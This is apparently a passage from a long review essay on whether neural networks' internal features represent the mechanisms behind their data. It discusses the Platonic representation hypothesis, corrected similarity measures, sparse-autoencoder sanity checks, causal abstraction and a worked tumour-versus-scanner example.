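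So gradient descent can find more orderly features when something besides the task favours them. But the penalty favours regularity, not accuracy. The networks with the most symmetrical features drew the butterfly's small body slightly worse than an ordinary network did. If a source is irregular, the same penalty would favour features more regular than the source.

Sheppard and colleagues see evidence for both unified and fractured features in large language models. Researchers have found orderly geometric arrangements for numbers, colours and days of the week, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when prompts were changed without altering their meaning. Sheppard and colleagues suggest that features may be unified for topics with plenty of training data and fractured elsewhere, which is plausible but untested.

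### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Kumar and colleagues argue against "representational optimism", the assumption that better performance brings better features. The most prominent argument for expecting good features from large models is in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024). The paper proposes that different networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality" as they grow larger and more capable.

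Comparing two networks unit by unit would be pointless, because their units have no common order. Huh and colleagues instead compare which inputs each network treats as similar. For every item $i$ in a set of $n$, they find its $k$ nearest neighbours according to network $f$ and according to network $g$, and calculate the average overlap:

$$m(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_f(i)\cap N_g(i)|}{k}$$

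The method also works for a vision model and a language model, if one processes pictures from Wikipedia and the other their captions. A score of 1 means the neighbours are always the same.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks had more similar internal features. Better language models also had features more similar to those of vision models, although they were trained only on text. The highest score between language and vision was 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. Chance alone would give about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 items, so the similarity is above chance but small. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the score indicates strong alignment or large remaining differences.

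Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect convergence. First, fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few. Second, larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend towards simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to grow with network size.

The skull is compatible with the first reason, since a single picture imposes few constraints. It counts somewhat against the third, because gradient descent did not find a simpler solution that existed in the same architecture, although the skull network was tiny.

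Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of separate events, and each event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together in time from random pairs. If it does this perfectly, the similarity it assigns to two observations (the product of their activation vectors) is

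$$\langle f(x_a), f(x_b)\rangle = \log\frac{P(x_a,x_b)}{P(x_a)\,P(x_b)} + c$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of short time windows, and both occur in 0.5%. They then occur together 50 times as often as they would by chance, and the logarithm of 50 is about 3.9. Since pictures and descriptions correspond one to one, their frequencies are the same, and a vision network and a language network both arrive at 3.9.

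Real observations don't meet the one-to-one condition. Huh and colleagues note that a caption leaves out most of a picture, and that no picture conveys the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". In their tests, more detailed captions improved the agreement.

Even in the ideal world, this result does not identify the mechanism. The figure of 3.9 is the same for lightning with thunder as for thunder with lightning, so we cannot tell from it which causes the other. Huh and colleagues use "a representation of reality" to mean a representation of the probabilities with which events occur together, and many mechanisms can produce the same probabilities.

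### How much of the agreement survives correction

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger, Wen and Brbić found that a network's size can inflate similarity scores. Wider networks have more activations per input, which on many measures raises the score even for unrelated networks. Depth can also raise it, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of a high score by luck.

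To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and repeated the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. They took as a threshold $\tau$ the score that only about 5% of these shuffled comparisons exceeded, and rescaled the original score $s$:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

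For example, a score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 becomes 0.17. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely agreement tracked the language model's capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation with capability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | similarities between all pairs of items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | the whole arrangement of items, after aligning the two networks | 0.89 | 0.39 |
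| Mutual nearest neighbours | which items are closest to each other | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the overall arrangement or even on how far apart the neighbours are. They call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. A correlation of about 0.4 is still consistent with some wider convergence, but the evidence for it is now much weaker. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also finds that performance is linked to similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and reports no consensus on what the networks are converging to.

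Agreement about neighbours requires fairly little. Two networks that distinguish dogs from bridges can both place a beagle closer to a terrier than to a bridge, even if they represent nothing about how dogs grow or bridges stand up. Agreement on individual features can also require little. *SharedSAE* (2026) trained one sparse autoencoder on four language models and found features that respond to the same word or construction in all four, such as the word "free". These features describe the text accurately but provide no evidence about what produced it.

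### From agreement to accuracy

Inferring that networks are accurate about the mechanism because they agree with each other requires a further premise. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) identifies this premise as the usually implicit assumption that learning inverts the process that generated the data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks align but rejects the inference that a Platonic reality lies behind them.

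Other causes could produce the same agreement. Language models train on much of the same web text, and people decide what to photograph and how to describe it. Shared tasks also affect agreement. CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, agreed with language models more than other vision models did, but this agreement fell after further training to classify images. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' preferences and the available hardware also make model designs more similar.

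Networks can also agree and be wrong about the mechanism. All four co-folding networks left ATP in a binding site that could no longer hold it, and the weather networks shared an unrealistically slow growth of tiny errors. Two networks that represent only the sum of two dice would arrange the 36 rolls identically, yet neither would represent the value of the red die. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy, which is that correlations alone don't settle whether a feature represents cats or anything with cat-like eyes. Finding the same feature in a second network wouldn't show which of the two it represents.

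To help tell these explanations apart, researchers could change the network design, the task, and the data collection one at a time, while keeping the source of the data the same. If the agreement disappeared when only the data collection changed, it would have come from the collection. If it remained through all these changes, the networks would probably share something about the source, though possibly only a coarse description of it.

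To rule that out, an experimenter must control the mechanism that produces the data and compare each network with that mechanism, as well as with the other networks. The proposal to train on many skulls could provide such a mechanism. The mouth and eyes would open independently in one set of pictures, while in another they would always open together, even though separate parts of the drawing program controlled them. Networks trained on the second set might all learn the same single feature for "open". Testing them on pictures with an open mouth and closed eyes would then show whether any had represented the two parts separately.

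## What separates the cases, and how to test a reading

The cases in the earlier sections differ in how far researchers could compare a network's features with a known mechanism:

| Case | Known about the mechanism | What the features were accurate about | Main evidence | Where they fell short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | everything | beliefs about the hidden state | probes, interventions | can't separate two equivalent machines |
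| Othello | everything | the board, especially discs that affect the next move | probes, interventions, mixed results on new tasks | no general rule found |
| Orbits | everything | the ellipse (long history) or the force (two positions) | probes | wrong forces after fine-tuning |
| MuZero | everything | values along the agent's usual paths | predicted rewards compared with real ones | unfamiliar actions |
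| Modular addition | everything | remainders, as angles | interventions, fully traced circuits | the same circles serve two procedures |
| Sums in language models | the rules, but not how each writer added | a sum's rough size and last digit | probes, interventions, patterns of error | the model's account of its own method |
| Proteins | the physics well, evolution partly | contacts, and which shapes suit which sequences | outputs, some interventions | binding sites that can no longer bind |
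| Weather | the physics well, but small motions are missing from the data | cyclones, and which winds and pressures occur together | probes, interventions | growth of tiny errors |
| Emotion | little | the emotion relevant to a passage, or the situation behind it | interventions | the label is in dispute |
| Truth | little | truth, common belief or something close to them | probes, some interventions | typos, some kinds of lie |
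| The skull | everything | the picture's colours | changes to weights | symmetry, separately movable parts |

When researchers knew the whole mechanism behind the data, they could say exactly what a feature left out, but they still disagree about how to interpret the features linked to emotion and truth.

### What pushes a network towards the mechanism

The cases differ in too many ways for the table to show what causes the differences. Proofs are better evidence, as are experiments that changed only one condition.

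Varied goals rule out models that are right about only one kind of success. The bound in *General agents contain world models* is as tight for an agent with a 90% failure rate on goals of up to 9,001 steps as for one with a 10% failure rate on goals of up to 1,001 steps. Longer goals can therefore make up for frequent failure, but Cifuentes showed that agents that choose at random need a failure rate below one half, however long the goals are.

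Changes to the mechanism have a similar effect. Researchers already knew that an accurate causal model is enough to adapt to such changes. *Robust agents learn causal world models* proves that an agent also needs one, and recovers causal links in simulated data from an agent's decisions alone.

A feature can track a law only if the law also varies across the training data. The network can build a constant law into its weights, where a probe of the activations won't find it. In the orbit simulations that fixed $GM$ at 1, for example, no feature could have tracked $GM$. The components that select Othello's rules appeared in networks that had trained on two sets of rules. So features for laws are scarce partly because of how researchers train networks and look for features.

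Limiting the history a network can use rules out some alternatives to the mechanism. Liu and colleagues obtained a precise force feature when they limited a network to two past positions. They chose two because they knew Newton's law needs no more, but someone studying an unknown process wouldn't know where to set the limit. They also suggest that only a network with the mechanism could predict situations unlike any in its training data, but they call this speculation.

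Shared weights can lead a network to represent more than its current task requires, such as Othello discs that don't affect the next move. The trained skull network drew only one picture, so it had no second task that could reuse its features.

A network may learn only functional properties when nothing in its training penalises confusing one mechanism with another. More sequences wouldn't distinguish the two mess3 machines, but in other cases the missing data exist or could exist. For example, MuZero's training data included few results of moves it rated poorly, co-folding networks were trained on few molecules that failed to bind, and the weather record omits small motions.

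### Testing a "tumour" feature

Suppose a network estimates from a chest scan how likely it is that the patient has a tumour. A researcher finds a feature that is usually active when there is one and labels it "tumour". All the numbers in this example are invented. The researcher has 1,000 scans from two machines:

| | Tumour | No tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, at a cancer centre | 360 | 40 |
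| Scanner B, at a general clinic | 60 | 540 |

The feature's activity matches the diagnosis in 877 scans, but a feature that tracked only the type of scanner would match it in 900, so the match is weaker support for the label than it looks. The feature could be tracking the scanner because each machine leaves its own fine grain in the image. Before testing the label, the researcher should write down this and anything else the feature might track.

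The next step is to find inputs on which the rivals differ. Here these are the 40 healthy patients on scanner A and the 60 patients with tumours on scanner B. In 87 of these 100 scans, the feature follows the scanner. But different kinds of patients go to the two hospitals, so the researcher also scans the same volunteers, with and without tumours, on both machines:

| | Average activity of the feature | Average tumour probability given by the network |
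|---|---|---|
| Scanner A, tumour | 8.4 | 92% |
| Scanner A, no tumour | 7.6 | 71% |
| Scanner B, tumour | 2.3 | 34% |
| Scanner B, no tumour | 1.5 | 7% |

Changing the machine changes the feature by 6.1, while a tumour changes it by only 0.8.

The researcher also needs baselines for any probe. Suppose a probe on the whole layer detects tumours in the original scans with 91% accuracy. The same probe on an untrained network reaches 89%, because even random weights preserve the grain, which reveals which scanner was used. On a new set in which half of each scanner's patients have tumours, the untrained network's score falls to 52% and the trained network's to 76%. The trained network therefore contains information about tumours, but most of it is outside this feature.

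Baselines can change the meaning of published scores in the same way. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* used Othello to test a transformer and Mamba, a network that carries forward a running summary of the sequence. After pretraining, the two had similar scores for giving identical boards the same answer. But pretraining had raised Mamba's score from 0.303 to 0.682, while the transformer had scored just as well without it.

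An intervention is most informative when the researcher predicts the size of the change in advance. Raising the feature should raise the tumour probability whether the correct label is "scanner" or "tumour", because the network treats scanner A as evidence of a tumour, but the two labels imply increases of different sizes. In scans of healthy people from scanner B, the feature averages 1.5 and the tumour probability averages 7%. If the feature carries the scanner's effect on the answer, raising it to 7.6 should give a probability of about 71%. If it carries the tumour's effect, raising it to 2.3 should give about 34%. Suppose the two edits give 68% and 10%, and edits of the same size in random directions change the probability by less than two points. The first result is then close to the "scanner" prediction, while the second is far below the "tumour" prediction.

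Another test is to train the network on a new task with only a few examples. These don't determine the answers for other inputs, so the network's answers there depend on what it tends to rely on. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, the kinds of network that did better on the inductive bias probe also learned three new Othello tasks better, though the comparison covered only five kinds. For the scans, the new task could be to judge whether a tumour has shrunk between two scans from the same machine. A tumour feature should help, but a scanner feature would be the same in both scans. If copies of the network trained on 100 such pairs reach 74% whether or not the researcher removes the feature in question, they evidently don't need it. Since training on a narrow set can damage existing features, the researcher should also fit a probe for shrinkage to the original network.

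The evidence now supports only the claim that, on images from these two machines, the feature mainly tracks the scanner and the network uses it as a sign of a tumour. The feature may instead respond to any fine-grained image, whichever machine produced it. Smoothing scanner A's images until their grain matches scanner B's would test that.

### Plausible features from random networks

A sparse autoencoder can find features with convincing labels even in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models and on copies with random weights. Another language model wrote a label for each feature, then used the label to judge where the feature would be active. In the largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, these judgements were about as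 accurate for the random copies as for the trained network. The difference in accuracy was larger in smaller models.

The scores fell almost to chance when Heap and colleagues gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared. This suggests that the labels work because of regularities in the text. A random network still starts from the same vector whenever a word occurs, so an autoencoder can find a feature for that word. Features became less tied to single words in later layers of the trained networks, but not in those of the random copies. A label such as "the word 'Tuesday'" is therefore weak evidence that training produced the feature, and a more abstract label is better evidence. The problem may be worse for text than for other data. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

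In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained networks but made parts of the autoencoder random. These autoencoders scored close to normal ones on how well labels predicted a feature's activity (0.87 versus 0.90), how well a single feature identified a concept (0.69 versus 0.72), and how well edits changed one fact without changing others (0.73 versus 0.72).

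These comparisons make autoencoders seem to learn less than they do. The closest matches came from a version in which each feature's direction could move away from its random start, as long as the cosine between the two stayed at 0.8 or more. Such a direction can still have a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to its start, which leaves considerable freedom. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the directions at their random starts, the editing score was only 0.57 to 0.62. In one setting, though, single features from the fixed version still identified concepts as well as normal ones did. With more than 70,000 features to choose from, a few will match almost any concept by chance.

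Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether autoencoders can recover known features. They built each artificial activation by adding together about 20 directions from a set of 3,200, using some directions much more often than others. All four kinds of autoencoder accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true directions, mainly the most common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while splitting them into the wrong directions. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders in general.

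### Matching any algorithm to any network

Researchers who want to know which algorithm a network follows often use a method called causal abstraction. They propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of the network's activations, and check whether changing those parts has the effect the algorithm predicts. One common form of the test is

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\big(\text{swap}(\phi(h),\ \phi(h_{\text{other}}))\big)$$

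Here $\phi$ converts the activations $h$ into a list of numbers of the same length, some of which represent a variable of the algorithm. The researcher replaces only those numbers with their values from another input, converts the list back into activations and runs the rest of the network.

For example, a language model might have to complete "Ann and Ben found a mango. Ben gave it to". An algorithm for this task could store whether the giver was named first or second, then answer with the other name. Here the giver was named second, so the answer is "Ann". Replacing the stored value with one from a text whose giver was named first should change the answer to "Ben".

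Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if $\phi$ can be any reversible function, a perfect match exists between any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it. The proof needs a few further assumptions, mainly that every layer keeps enough information to identify the input and that some setting of each layer's activations produces each possible output. The match exists because a sufficiently flexible $\phi$ can then identify the input, calculate the algorithm's variables itself and choose activations that give the desired answer.

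Sutter and colleagues matched the name algorithm to language models with random weights, which couldn't do the task, and reached 100% accuracy on the swaps. One of the models, with 410 million parameters, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a flexible $\phi$ matched the algorithm to the model almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model.

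The theorem is less of a problem in practice than it might seem, because the proof shows only that a suitable $\phi$ exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. In another experiment, one algorithm for a yes-or-no task stayed at about 50% with every kind of map, and Sutter and colleagues think even their flexible map was too small for it. But the results for random models still show that a high score means little without a limit on $\phi$.

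Restricting $\phi$ to linear maps is the usual remedy, but it assumes that networks store the relevant variables linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained language model is known to store a causal variable nonlinearly, though small recurrent networks that repeat sequences do. This is limited support for the assumption, because researchers have mostly looked for linear representations. Even a simple map may not single out one algorithm, since Sutter and colleagues also cite work in which many algorithms match the same network. A convincing match should therefore use a simple map, fail on a random copy of the network and beat rival algorithms on the same swaps.

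### What a label refers to

Feature labels come from people's vocabulary, or from a language model that learned its vocabulary from people. A network may track a combination of grain, brightness and position that has no name, and then "tumour" and "scanner" are both approximations. Probes are also limited to what people think to look for, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that theirs could find only quantities they already knew about.

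The word "feature" adds to the confusion because, as Williams and colleagues point out, it can mean either a pattern inside a network or the thing the pattern represents. Philosophers call these the vehicle and its content. Some philosophers of science further distinguish parametric, diagnostic and real-world features. In the hospital example, the parametric feature is a direction in the activations, the diagnostic feature is the grain that helps the network answer, and the real-world feature is the tumour. Probes and interventions can connect the direction with the grain, but connecting the grain with tumours requires knowing which patients go to which machine.

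Some philosophers think a vehicle's content depends on what information it carries and how the system uses it, while others think it depends on whether relations inside the system mirror relations outside it. Mess3 is a difficult case for the second kind of theory because the network's fractal mirrors the beliefs about two different machines equally well. Theories that appeal to use are more helpful to experimenters because they suggest tests. Williams and colleagues describe work by the philosopher Jacqueline Harding that turns such theories into recommendations for choosing probes and interventions. Harding argues that one popular method of erasing information from activations can't separate the proposed content from a confounding one.

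Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct division into features, and suggest judging divisions by how well they serve a purpose. This seems right about how finely to divide features, since whether to use one feature for tumours or separate ones for large and small tumours depends on what the researcher wants to know. But some labels are wrong whatever the purpose, such as calling a scanner feature "tumour".

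Kieval argues in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that probes and interventions mainly explain the network and may not justify conclusions about what it models. Kieval thinks such conclusions are better justified when the network's design builds in existing theory about the subject. The weather and protein networks only partly support this proposal. NeuralGCM-ENS, which includes physical equations, reproduced the transfer of energy between scales, but physical constraints didn't make Boltz-1 more accurate on unfamiliar complexes.

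A network can also act on something that none of its features represents. There are good reasons to doubt the strong feature hypothesis, the view that features with simple meanings, each with its own direction, account for everything a network computes. A chess program may choose a move because of a long search through possible replies, without storing the reason anywhere. Some features may make sense only as steps in a calculation, like a counter that records how many times a loop has run. Even a complete list of features could therefore miss important behaviour. In the hospital's network, the list might have no entry for "overlooks tumours at the general clinic", although the network gives patients with tumours there an average probability of only 34%.
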